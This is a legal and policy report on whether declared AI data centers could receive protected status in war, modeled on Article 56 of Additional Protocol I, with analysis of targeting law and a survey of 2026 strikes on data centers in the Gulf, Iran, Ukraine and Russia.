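# Protected Status for Declared AI Data Centers under the Law of Armed Conflict

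## The proposal and the law it relies on

A data center is a building, or a campus of them, full of networked computer servers. The largest ones now train and run artificial intelligence, and researchers have drafted international agreements under which states would report where these sites are and let outsiders check what happens inside. Under the protected-status proposal, a state would declare the location, capacity and permitted uses of its large AI data centers, leave them exposed (above ground and neither hidden nor hardened against attack), and allow outside checks. In return, other states would promise not to attack those sites in war.

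No treaty in force gives data centers immunity from attack as a class, and the AI agreements that would call for declaring them are only drafts. The proposed protection is modeled on Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Article 56 protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations because an attack on one of them could kill many people living nearby.

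### Why an AI agreement would want it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of AI training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. Much of the draft concerns verification, because neither leading state would trust the other not to run a secret project. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have standing physical access to the chips.

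*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI governance initiative, finds that verifying rules on AI work in data centers looks possible within a few years, even on pessimistic assumptions, if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would put purpose-built verification hardware inside the data centers. All of this depends on inspectors knowing which buildings to visit.

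The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book that argues against building superintelligence, carries a draft treaty with the same 16-chip limit. According to the treaty's notes, sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find from their footprint and power draw, and sites with 10,000 are probably easy to find too. Whether a search would find sites with 1,000 is unclear, and finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

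A state that expects an attack has reasons to move down that scale. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes data centers as often the size of small cities, hard to hide and extremely costly to secure against physical attack. If defense costs too much, a government can bury its computing power or split it up. Eight days after Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf on March 1, 2026, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) advised governments in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* to prioritize geographic dispersion. That is sensible advice for surviving a war, but it makes chips harder to count.

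It is less clear how much fear of attack hinders verification. Ten sites of 10,000 chips are probably not much harder to find than one of 100,000, and a buried data center still needs a power supply that might be detected. The damage to verification becomes serious when a state goes well below 10,000 chips a site, which presumably makes its computing less efficient. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the large sites are, so declaring them may reveal little. Fear of attack is a reason to hide data centers, but hiding them is expensive, and a promise of immunity would matter most to a state that is still deciding how to design its next sites.

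### Neighboring proposals

No published text appears to propose this whole exchange for AI computing, so one has to assemble it from related proposals, most of which include only half of it. Scher and colleagues propose the openness, and they mention security among the benefits that might attract more states, which leaves room for a no-attack pledge.

The closest thing to the pledge itself is a remark in the treaty notes at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: "alternative treaties might prefer to proscribe treating AI datacenters as military facilities". The remark is weak support because "proscribe" may well be a slip for "prescribe". The reason given is that data centers can pose grave security threats, which is a better reason to require military treatment than to forbid it. According to the same notes, gathering chips in declared places would make it easier for the parties to destroy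 them if one member kept violating the treaty. A no-attack promise inside such a treaty would need an exception for enforcement, or the promise would conflict with the enforcement.

Other suggestions for protecting infrastructure do not include inspections or any other plan for checking AI development. Inverarity (2026), in *The world’s internet infrastructure is under threat*, calls for an international legal framework to safeguard data centers and seabed cables. An article on CircleID, a site about internet governance, suggests debating whether AI infrastructure that is not exclusively military should have a status like that of "public utilities". Similar ideas about cyber operations are older. Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a proposal for a treaty that would act on the UN secretary-general's call to make critical infrastructure a zone free of cyberattacks. The proposal also mentions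 a 2023 suggestion from the German Council on Foreign Relations that pairs of states declare certain infrastructure off limits.

India and Pakistan already exchange lists of nuclear installations that they have agreed not to attack. They signed the agreement in 1988 and exchange the lists every January 1. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports the 35th consecutive exchange. The Stimson Center's *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement* argues that an updated agreement could set a precedent for other kinds of critical facility.

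### The law the promise would have to fit

Two separate bodies of law apply when one state bombs another. The law on the use of force, which rests on the UN Charter, governs whether a state may use or threaten force. Article 2(4) prohibits it, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the March strikes, therefore considers only whether the data centers were lawful targets, not whether Iran had any right to strike the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain.

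Protected status would belong to the law of armed conflict. That suits a state that gives up secrecy, because the protection would hold even if that state had started the war, and an enemy could not set it aside merely by claiming self-defense. The protection would also cover an opening strike in peacetime, because hostilities between two states are enough to create an armed conflict. According to Just Security, Iran's bombardment created one with the UAE and another with Bahrain. But until hostilities begin, the UN Charter governs a threat to destroy a rival's data centers, and a clause written for wartime would not cover that threat unless its drafters included it.

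The law of armed conflict comes partly from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and partly from custom, which is general practice that states accept as law and which binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty. The difference matters a good deal for the Protocol because some states have not joined it. A United Nations list counts 174 parties as of June 14, 2024. China and the UAE joined in 1983, Bahrain in 1986, Russia in 1989 and Ukraine in 1990; China, Russia and the UAE attached reservations or declarations. The list includes the United States and Israel only as parties to a 2005 protocol that created an additional protective emblem, and it does not include Iran.

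Customary law therefore governed Iran's strikes, although both of the states it hit are parties to the Protocol. Customary law would also govern a war between the United States and China, the two states most needed for the kind of AI agreement Scher and colleagues describe. Adding data centers to the list in Article 56 would therefore not create a treaty duty between them. That duty would have to come from the AI agreement itself or another treaty that both had joined. Being outside the Protocol need not prevent this, since India and Pakistan are not parties either and wrote their own pact.

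Some of the Protocol's rules do bind non-parties as customary law. The important one here is the definition of a military objective (roughly, an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage). CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, an entry in an online toolkit from the NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Tallinn, notes that certain non-parties and the International Committee of the Red Cross accept this definition as custom. But a state can accept the definition as custom without accepting Article 56.

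Most objects have only general protection. Anything that is not a military objective is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it. An object that becomes a military objective loses that immunity, but two rules still protect its civilian surroundings. Proportionality bans an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and parties to the conflict must take feasible precautions.

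Special protection goes further and covers named classes of objects. A 2019 French government statement, reproduced by CCDCOE, lists medical units, cultural property, the natural environment, objects that the civilian population needs to survive, and installations containing dangerous forces (the Protocol's term for what a broken dam, dyke or nuclear power station would release). France extends this protection to the computers and data that such objects need to operate, so a server may share the protection of the hospital it serves. The list does not include data centers as such. Some special protection applies even to military objectives. Article 56, with some exceptions, prohibits attacking a dam that an army relies on if the attack may release the water and cause severe losses among civilians.

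### The case in five premises

The argument for extending something like this to declared AI data centers runs as follows.

1. Ordinary law leaves a data center with military users open to attack.
2. The law can shield an object even when it is a military objective.
3. The reasons for doing so apply to declared AI data centers.
4. A state can keep military use out of such a site, or keep it low, and can show that it has.
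5. States would stop attacking, and threatening to attack, such sites.

Lawyers largely agree that having military users can make a data center a lawful target. UNIDIR accepts that a site with both civilian and military users may be a legitimate target, and The Intercept (2026), noting how eagerly Amazon, Google and Meta work with the Pentagon, suggests that server farms may now have the same legal standing as bomb factories. Just Security is more careful, saying that the particular data center has to serve the armed forces and that a company's contract with them is not enough.

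Article 56 shows that the law can protect a military objective, at least among states that have accepted it. But it does so because of the physical danger an attack could cause, which makes it difficult to extend to computing. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, argues that the logic of protecting nuclear power stations should also cover other nuclear facilities where an attack would create comparable risks. If those facilities need a special argument, data centers need a stronger one, since burning chips release nothing like floodwater or radiation. Advocates would have to rely on something else, perhaps the loss of civilian services or the common interest in being able to check on AI. Inverarity reports that such services were disrupted in March, when mobile banking failed intermittently and a delivery platform took 48 hours to recover fully, but this was far less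 severe than a burst dam.

The claim that ordinary law leaves these sites open to attack is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a state can keep military work out of them. A site with no military users, present or planned, is a civilian object, and ordinary law already forbids attacking it. In that case, a new status could mostly add proof that the site is civilian. Iranian state television described the March strikes as a way "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Just Security replies that an attacker has to settle that question before attacking, and that on the prevailing view an object in doubt counts as civilian. A declaration backed by inspectors would leave less room for doubt, honest or pretended. For a site that does have some military users, the new status would add a true immunity, but it would demand more of the other side, which would have to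 spare something that helps its enemy fight.

Keeping military users out of declared data centers may be hard. UNIDIR expects armed forces to rely more on commercial cloud companies, because only those companies can currently run computing at the scale armed forces need. It leaves open whether the duty to take precautions requires strict physical separation of civilian and military data centers. Even if a Gulf state kept its own forces out of a declared site, a foreign army could run its work there from another continent.

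Commentators are most pessimistic about whether states would keep such a promise. An expert named Shires told Euronews (2026) that the "agreement route" was unlikely to work if opponents were willing to attack critical infrastructure, and he proposed a missile shield like Israel's Iron Dome. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, doubts that Iran or Russia would care about the legal line between combatants and industry. Both judgments concern adversaries that were already striking infrastructure. The bargain would be offered first to states that wanted an AI agreement. They would have a reason to keep it, because if they broke it, their own declared sites could be attacked and their rivals could go back to hiding data centers. That might be enough to hold the United States and China to the bargain, but it would do little for the UAE or Bahrain unless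 Iran also joined.

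## When a data center may lawfully be attacked

The first premise of the argument for protection is that ordinary law leaves a data center with military users open to attack. Suppose a company runs a 100-megawatt AI data center in a country at war and rents 4 megawatts to that country's army, which uses them to analyze drone and satellite images. Civilian customers use the other 96 to train commercial models and run services such as banking apps and hospital software. If each H100 chip takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the army has a little under 3,000 chips and the civilians have nearly 70,000.

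This hypothetical site has no special status. Before bombing it, an enemy commander would have to decide whether it is a military objective, whether the evidence for that is sufficient, whether the strike would do excessive harm to civilians, and whether a less harmful method would work as well. The answers depend a good deal on which interpretation of the law the commander follows.

### The definition of a military objective

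Article 52(2) of the Protocol defines a military objective more exactly. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralizing all or part of it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

An object contributes by nature if it is military in itself. France's 2019 statement, reproduced by CCDCOE, gives army workstations and command networks as examples. An object contributes by location if the place itself matters to the fighting. According to the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two West Point law professors, an ordinary data center is unlikely to qualify in either way unless it belongs to a military installation or stands on one. The other two criteria are use, meaning what the object does now, and purpose, meaning what its owner or the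 army intends to do with it later. The 100-megawatt site would qualify by use.

Just Security considers the threshold for an effective contribution fairly low. Under the US Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's guide for its commanders and lawyers, the contribution need not be direct or proximate. A study group of the International Law Association set a stricter standard, "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". Analyzing images to find targets meets both standards. Storing personnel files for civilian park rangers, an example from Just Security, meets neither. An army's payroll system would probably meet the US standard but could well fail the study group's.

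The requirement of a definite advantage does more to restrain an attacker. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commentary on the Protocol rules out attacks that offer only "potential or indeterminate advantages". The US manual also excludes hypothetical advantages, but it does not require the advantage to be immediate. Because the advantage depends on circumstances at the time, a data center that is a military objective can become a civilian object after the army moves its work elsewhere.

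### What the army does with its share

If the army used its 4 megawatts only to store intelligence, the site would still make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it would usually offer a definite military advantage. The size of that advantage depends on whether copies of the intelligence exist elsewhere.

Running a model that identifies targets is a clearer case, because a strike would interrupt work that the army needs at that moment. Delays in moving data can make AI useless in a fast operation, so armed forces want computing close to the fighting. According to Just Security, this made any military use of the Amazon sites in the Gulf more likely to involve running AI than storing data.

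According to Just Security, training a military model also qualifies if the training is under way or the army plans to do it at the data center. If the model would be ready in three months, a commander can describe what stopping it would achieve, but the military advantage looks hypothetical if the run is an early experiment that may produce nothing before the war ends.

Just Security is clear that the army's past training of a model at the site is not enough to make the site a lawful target. The finished model is a file that the army can run elsewhere, so bombing the site would not take it away. The site might still qualify by purpose if the army planned to return there to train the next version.

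Lawyers disagree most about a site that has no military work on it but belongs to a company with a military contract. Just Security does not accept the contract as enough, and would treat the site as a target only if the army were almost certain to use it. The Lieber Institute article argues that a data center may qualify even when the armed forces are not using it, and that a contract for military use of the equipment can be sufficient evidence of what an enemy intends. The two may disagree less than they appear to, since a contract for servers in a named building is much better evidence than a contract with a company that owns hundreds of buildings.

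They also suggest that privately owned servers might qualify as lawful targets because of their capabilities, since specialized computers with exceptional processing power could give an enemy another source of computing for battlefield simulations. This differs from Just Security's position. The difference matters a great deal for an AI agreement because states would have to declare their most powerful sites, and if capability were enough, declaring a site would amount to listing it as a target.

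The capability argument seems weak as a statement of current law, because almost any large computer could run a simulation and the test requires more than a hypothetical contribution. The professors themselves reject any presumption that such sites are targets, and they accept that even a very valuable computer may not qualify as one if the enemy has several alternatives. But they base their claim that the law has long allowed attacks on infrastructure for its military potential on a study of state practice, with oil refineries as an example. A government that wanted to strike a rival's largest AI site could make a similar argument.

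### Objects that sustain the war effort

The United States also treats some economic targets as lawful to attack. A 1989 US Navy handbook allowed attacks on those that "indirectly but effectively support and sustain the enemy's war-fighting capability". The 2009 Military Commissions Act extends the definition of a military objective to objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining capability". In its campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), which began in 2014, the United States followed this approach by bombing banks, stores of cash, oil wells and tanker trucks because they funded the group's fighting.

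By the same reasoning, the 100-megawatt site might be a target even without its army tenant. If exports of AI services funded a large part of the country's war budget, they would sustain the war much as oil sustained ISIS.

The objection to the American reading of Article 52(2) is that an object must contribute to military action, and money can be connected to almost anything. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (2025), point out that the category can include banks, bakeries and refineries that are just as essential to civilians. They also deny that the American reading has become customary law, because only a small handful of states have endorsed it and those states look mainly to one another for support. Several NATO countries refused to attack poppy production in Afghanistan, although drug profits funded the insurgents there. French, Russian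 and British leaders, however, publicly justified strikes on ISIS oil by pointing to the money it raised, so the doctrine, though contested, has support from more than one government.

"Dual-use" is a label for objects that serve both civilians and armed forces, but the law gives these objects no separate status. Hathaway and her colleagues trace the practice of striking them from the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition bombed Iraqi bridges and electrical infrastructure, through the NATO campaigns in Bosnia and Yugoslavia to the invasion of Iraq and the war against ISIS. By their account, each expansion of the practice serves as a precedent in the next war.

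For the ISIS campaign, they compared 9,611 entries in the coalition's strike summaries from October 2014 to December 2018 with more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties and with on-site reporting. They concluded that strikes on dual-use objects were far more common than the public summaries suggested. This shows how far a military with many lawyers can stretch the category. But the evidence comes from one coalition's war against an armed group that lived among civilians, so it is a poor guide to how the United States or China would treat the other's data centers.

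Governments also judge their enemies' strikes more strictly than their own. Under the US manual, power stations generally qualify as military objectives. When Russia attacked Ukraine's grid, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called it a war crime. The two positions are compatible in theory, because he was condemning excessive harm to civilians as well as the choice of target. But the International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants over the grid attacks, so governments cannot assume that calling a target "dual-use" will justify attacking it.

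### When the attacker is unsure

From outside, the enemy can see the building and its power lines but not who uses which servers. Under Article 52, an object that normally serves civilian purposes is presumed to be in civilian use when there is doubt. Germany applies this presumption only if substantive doubts remain after a careful assessment. France applies it without requiring that assessment first.

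For years the United States rejected the presumption of civilian status. Its 2015 manual stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists", according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The Pentagon reversed this in July 2023, and American commanders must now presume that an object is protected unless the information available to them indicates that it is a military objective. A lawyer who had advised commanders on targets objected, in a separate Lieber Institute post on the *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, that some doubt almost always exists and that nobody had stated how much certainty would overcome the presumption.

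That objection is fair, and the problem extends beyond the United States. Just Security treats doubt as a matter of degree. How much a commander needs to know depends on the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm a mistake would cause. In one such mistake, in March 2017, the coalition bombed a three-story building near Raqqa in Syria and maintained that only ISIS was using it. Human Rights Watch found that displaced families had been living there and documented at least 40 civilian deaths, a number the coalition later accepted.

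The presumption helps protect the 100-megawatt site only while the army's tenancy stays secret. If the company truthfully declared the site and reported 4 megawatts of military use, it would remove the doubt on which the presumption depends. Ordinary law therefore gives a state with military tenants in its data centers a reason not to declare those centers, or to declare them falsely. A site without military tenants, by contrast, gains from openness. The presumption might also weaken over time. It covers objects that normally serve civilians, and if armies routinely rented space in large AI data centers, an attacker could argue that those centers no longer qualify.

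### One tenant, one target

If the enemy knows about the army's 4 megawatts, the whole building is a military objective under the prevailing view. The International Law Association's study group writes that once an object is put to a qualifying use, "the entire object becomes a lawful target". Hathaway and her colleagues give the example of an apartment building in which one of the thirty apartments holds weapons. In the US and Israeli view, the entire building is a military objective. The army's 4 percent share of the data center is only slightly larger than one apartment in thirty.

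A few sources disagree. Costa Rica's position on cyber operations is that attackers must individually assess each computer, cable or router that they can separate from the rest. The Lieber Institute article also assesses a data center's buildings, servers and data individually. This approach works well for a hacker who can disable the army's servers and leave the others running, but a bomb cannot do this.

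Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, argue instead that attacking a shared data center may be indiscriminate, meaning that it hits military and civilian objects without distinction, because a bomb cannot pick out the military servers. They rely on a rule in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, against a cyberattack on a whole data center when a more focused one is possible. But that rule applies only when a narrower method is available. If none is, and the building itself is the military objective, a bomb that destroys the building hits a lawful target. Their argument works only if the civilian servers are separate objects, contrary to the prevailing view.

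The layout of the site may therefore matter more than the army's percentage. If the 100 megawatts are in one building, the army's tenancy exposes the whole building to attack. If they are spread over four buildings and the army rents space in one, the other three should remain civilian objects. Even that is somewhat uncertain, because lawyers disagree about how to treat an area target such as a military base with civilian buildings on it. If one substation powers all four buildings, it also serves the army and may itself be a target, and losing it would shut down the whole campus.

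### Weighing the civilian harm

Even if the building is a military objective, the strike must be proportionate, and lawyers disagree about which civilian harm counts. The United States and Israel hold that the building is a single military objective, so nothing inside it counts as civilian property and the attacker need not consider damage to the 96 megawatts of civilian servers. On the ICRC's view, which Just Security also describes as widely accepted, the attacker must count that damage.

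The civilian servers in this case hold around $2 billion worth of chips, at about $30,000 a chip. The ICRC's view counts that value, and the US and Israeli view does not. Both views count the people in the building, the neighboring buildings and any fire that spreads to them. Data centers employ few people for their size, and Moffet and Travers note that most are in less populated industrial zones. An attacker who ignores the civilian servers may therefore have very little civilian harm to weigh.

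Lost services might add to the harm that counts. Both views include indirect harm that ends in death, injury or physical damage, so an attacker who could foresee that hospitals would lose critical systems would have to count the consequences for patients. Inconvenience alone does not count, and trouble reaching a bank account would count only if it led to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function is harm if nothing physical follows from it.

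Moffet and Travers expect this indirect harm to be extensive, since software now helps run water supplies, electricity and transport. A fire at a data center in Strasbourg in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million web pages. But an attacker has to consider only foreseeable effects, and companies seldom reveal which services a building hosts. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) advises technology companies to publicize the civilian nature of their sites and the harm that an attack would do, because an attacker must then take that information into account. A declaration under an AI agreement could also provide this information.

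Proportionality protects some data centers much better than others. Many people depend from hour to hour on a data center that hosts hospital records and water systems. Almost no one depends that way on a site that only trains AI models, and destroying it would cost its owner a great deal of money but endanger few people elsewhere. Proportionality therefore probably gives the least protection to large training sites, which would be the main concern of an AI agreement.

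It is also unsettled whether lost data counts, because states disagree about whether data is an "object" in the legal sense. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found that only 11 states had taken a position. Seven thought data is an object, two thought it is not, and two wanted further study. Israel says it is not, because objects are tangible things.

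In one example, malware disrupts the power supply of two data centers and starts fires. One center runs military simulations and the other holds social security data. The attacker counts the damaged building and servers when assessing proportionality, but counts the lost records only if data is an object. In a second example, the malware deletes data but causes no physical damage. States that require physical harm before they call an operation an attack would not apply proportionality to it.

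If the 100-megawatt site is bombed, the legal status of data changes the result only if the attacker also counts harm to the civilian part of the building. An attacker who follows the US and Israeli view on buildings would presumably not count harm to the civilian data either.

### Backup sites

The army may keep copies of its images elsewhere, and sources differ on how this affects the enemy's case for a strike. UNIDIR holds that the military advantage must be assessed without regard to backups. According to Just Security, destroying one of several copies still offers a definite advantage, so the site remains a military objective, but the advantage is small and can justify less civilian harm. According to the Lieber Institute article, if the same information exists in several places, destroying one server might offer no definite advantage, in which case the server would not be a military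 objective.

UNIDIR does not explain its position. One possible reason is that a well-designed network would otherwise be immune from attack, since its operator could cite the other sites as backups for each one. Just Security's approach seems closer to the text, because a working copy in another city is surely among the "circumstances ruling at the time". It also avoids that immunity, since the site remains a military objective and only the permitted civilian harm decreases. Whichever approach attackers take, they should apply it to both military advantage and civilian harm, so those who ignore the army's backups cannot assume that every bank and hospital has perfect ones.

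Backups matter less for AI work than for storage. An army can easily copy its images to another site, but it may struggle to find another 3,000 chips in the middle of a war, and its image analysis stops until it finds them.

Before the strike, the attacker must also take feasible precautions, which means verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the harm looks excessive. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition usually bombed dual-use facilities at night, when fewer people were inside. On the ICRC's view, precautions extend to the civilian servers. If a cyber operation could cut off the army's access, or a small weapon could destroy only the army's part of the building, the attacker would have to choose that option over a larger strike.

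Under the US and Israeli view, bombing the whole building at night would probably be lawful if the attacker had good evidence that the army was using the site, even though 96 percent of it serves civilians. Under the ICRC's view, the strike's lawfulness depends on the army's alternatives. If the army could resume its analysis elsewhere within a day, destroying some $2 billion in civilian chips and cutting off the services that ran on them would be hard to justify. If the site did most of the army's image analysis during an offensive, the strike might be lawful under that view too. No formula exists for weighing military advantage against civilian harm, and commanders would disagree about cases in between.

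### The duty to separate

The state that hosts the data center has duties of its own. Under Article 58 of the Protocol, and under a similar customary rule, a party to a conflict must do what is feasible to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of attacks. Just Security derives three options for data centers from this:

- An army can stay out of data centers that serve civilians. South Korea built a centralized one for its defense documents, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected.
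- An army that needs commercial providers can keep its classified data in physically separate facilities. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centers for the Pentagon.
- If neither is possible, the army can at least avoid sites that hold critical civilian data such as health or banking records.

A state must do only as much of this as is feasible, and what is feasible depends partly on military success. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it advanced chips and capabilities it could not obtain from state-owned data centers alone. Moffet and Travers are much stricter. They compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area and think states must physically separate civilian data centers from those the military uses for targeting.

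The practical obstacle is that cloud companies often run military and civilian customers on the same hardware and separate them only in software, through access controls and virtual machines. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown who advise companies, doubt that many could fully separate them at present. They suggest labeling military workloads as a partial measure. Labels could help an attacker using a cyber weapon identify those workloads, but they would not protect a server in a building that the attacker intends to bomb.

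If a state fails to separate its military objectives from civilian sites, its enemy must still follow the rules. In 1990 W. Hays Parks, an influential US Army lawyer, claimed that the defender bears the main responsibility for civilian casualties in such cases and the attacker little or none. Hathaway and her colleagues regard that as contrary to the law. The United States warned in 2012 against abuse by defenders, stating that states may not use civilian infrastructure to try to shield military objectives from attack. If a protected status covered sites with army tenants, critics would say that it rewarded this kind of shielding.

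Separating the army's computing from the rest of the 100-megawatt site would cost little compared with the value of what it protects. If the company moved the army's 4 megawatts into a small building with its own power supply, some distance from the rest, the enemy could still attack the small building. The large one would be a civilian object, and even on the US and Israeli view the attacker would have to count any damage to it. An attacker could then justify targeting the large building only by arguing that its computing power or revenue made it a military objective, and both arguments are much weaker than one based on the army's use of the building.

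## Attacks on data centers in 2026 and how they were justified

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers, and US or Israeli forces apparently did too. The commander in the hypothetical case of the 100-megawatt site knew how much of the building the army rented. None of the real attackers seems to have published evidence nearly that specific.

### The Gulf and Tehran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. On March 1 Iran sent Shahed 136 drones against two Amazon data centers in the UAE, causing power cuts and a fire. According to Just Security, the damage grew as firefighters fought the blaze. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, apparently because a drone hit something nearby, and it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the data center. Georgia Tech describes the attacks as the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data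 centers in wartime.

Half a year later, in September, Amazon said it was still "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites, according to Mint's *Decoded*. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, so the lasting losses probably fell on those who had kept their data in one place.

Iran went on to threaten whole companies. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, according to *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. On March 31 Iranian state media announced that Iran would target American companies and named at least twelve. Georgia Tech, citing the Financial Times, reports that a drone struck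 an Amazon data center in Bahrain on April 1. On April 2 Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again on July 21.

Iranian data centers were also attacked. On March 11 a missile hit a Tehran data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. US or Israeli forces apparently fired it, according to a Jerusalem Post report that Georgia Tech cites. SMEX, a digital-rights group in Beirut, refers to reports of strikes on at least two data centers in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the IRGC. By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, according to Egypt Independent.

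### Ukraine and Russia

In mid-September Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications companies, most of them in Kyiv. On September 23 an attack destroyed the Kyiv data center of the hosting company MiroHost. Only about one client in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, according to *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, the Ukrainian translation of a Scientific American article by Stokel-Walker.

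Two days later Russia attacked Kyiv's Solomianskyi district. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports at least three killed and seven injured, though it is unclear how many of them were at or near a data center. *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that about 100,000 households lost their internet connection in the September strikes and that Ukrainian companies started moving data abroad.

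Ukraine struck back in October. Its main target was Yandex, a company that provides Russians with search, maps, taxis, payments and cloud computing. The dates come from Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026):

- October 8: a Yandex data center in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region.
- October 9: a Yandex data center in Kaluga. The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point said that the site was Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, and that the strike disabled several of its modules, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026).
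- October 11: a Yandex data center in Vladimir.
- October 14: a data center and AI hub in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank. Mint describes it as still under construction, which would explain why a senior Sberbank manager said the attack had not affected operations.
- October 18: a data center in St. Petersburg that serves VKontakte, a social network.

Russia continued its attacks on data centers. On October 19 a ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at a Datagroup data center, and the company said it could not bring the site back into operation, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). In November Russian drones hit MKM Telecom's server rooms, and on December 2 they hit a data center in Dnipro.

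The Yandex strikes disrupted banking, online shopping, maps and ride-hailing across Russia, and arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. Most of the main cloud services returned within days. NDTV's *Ukraine Strike On 'Russian Google' Leaves Millions With No Access To Money* supports its headline with only a few accounts given to NBC News. A blogger in St. Petersburg could not pay for utilities or buy food for her small child for days, and some people had trouble entering their homes because their digital keys had stopped working. Of these disruptions, several days without money for food comes closest to the kind of harm that counts in a proportionality assessment.

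The damage to AI computing may last much longer. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, including one that ranked 19th in the world, and Mint reports that all three were at the sites Ukraine struck. They used Nvidia A100 chips, which are older than the H100 and which Russia would struggle to replace under sanctions. Satellite images showed serious damage to the buildings, but Yandex did not disclose what it had lost. Most of the experts the Associated Press consulted expected repairs to take months or years. But *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026), on the Armenian site mitk.am, quotes Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, as saying that nobody really knew the extent of the damage.

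Burning data centers may also pollute their surroundings. The Conflict and Environment Observatory, a British nonprofit, warned that generator fuel, batteries and burning plastics could release heavy metals and dioxins, according to HeadTopics' *우크라이나 데이터센터 폭격, 환경오염 위험성 경고*, a Korean news item. The group also said the data needed to estimate the risk was badly lacking, so the danger is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it at the bombed sites.

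Ukraine lost less from each strike than Russia did because it had stored critical data in allied European countries, whereas Russian law requires companies to keep data in Russia. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, expected Russian companies to start renting computing abroad. This is a fairly mild form of the dispersal that would worry inspectors, because servers rented in another country's large data center are still easy to count if that country has declared the site.

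### The reasons given and the evidence for them

Iran's explanation changed during the year. In March state television said the strikes were meant to find out what role the data centers played. After the July attack the IRGC wrote on Telegram that it had hit Amazon again because the company provides cloud services to US military intelligence. Amazon has shared a large Pentagon cloud contract with Microsoft, Google and Oracle since 2023, but neither the contract nor the IRGC's statement shows what was running in the buildings that Iran hit.

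Just Security found no public information that any armed force had used the sites struck in March. It also questioned whether the US military stored data there, because US rules require cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorizes an exception. Those rules concern storage, however, and running AI models was the more likely military use of these sites. The US military reportedly kept using Anthropic's Claude during the war, presumably on Amazon's servers, though nobody has said publicly which ones. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped US forces find and prioritize about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, and concludes that commercial data centers supporting such work may qualify as military objectives in some circumstances.

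Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful unless an armed force was using the Amazon sites or was almost certain to do so. *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*, published by the Iranian news agency Mehr News, sets out nearly the same test, including the need to examine a site's actual role in military operations. It then declares Iran's strikes legitimate on the grounds that the data centers supported American operations, which is the claim it needed to prove.

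The strikes in Tehran are harder to assess, since even the attribution of the Bank Sepah missile is an inference. If one of the sites did process data for the IRGC, its attackers have a straightforward argument that this use made it a military objective. A strike on a bank's data center is harder to justify, because only the contested American doctrine of war-sustaining targets might cover a bank that finances the armed forces.

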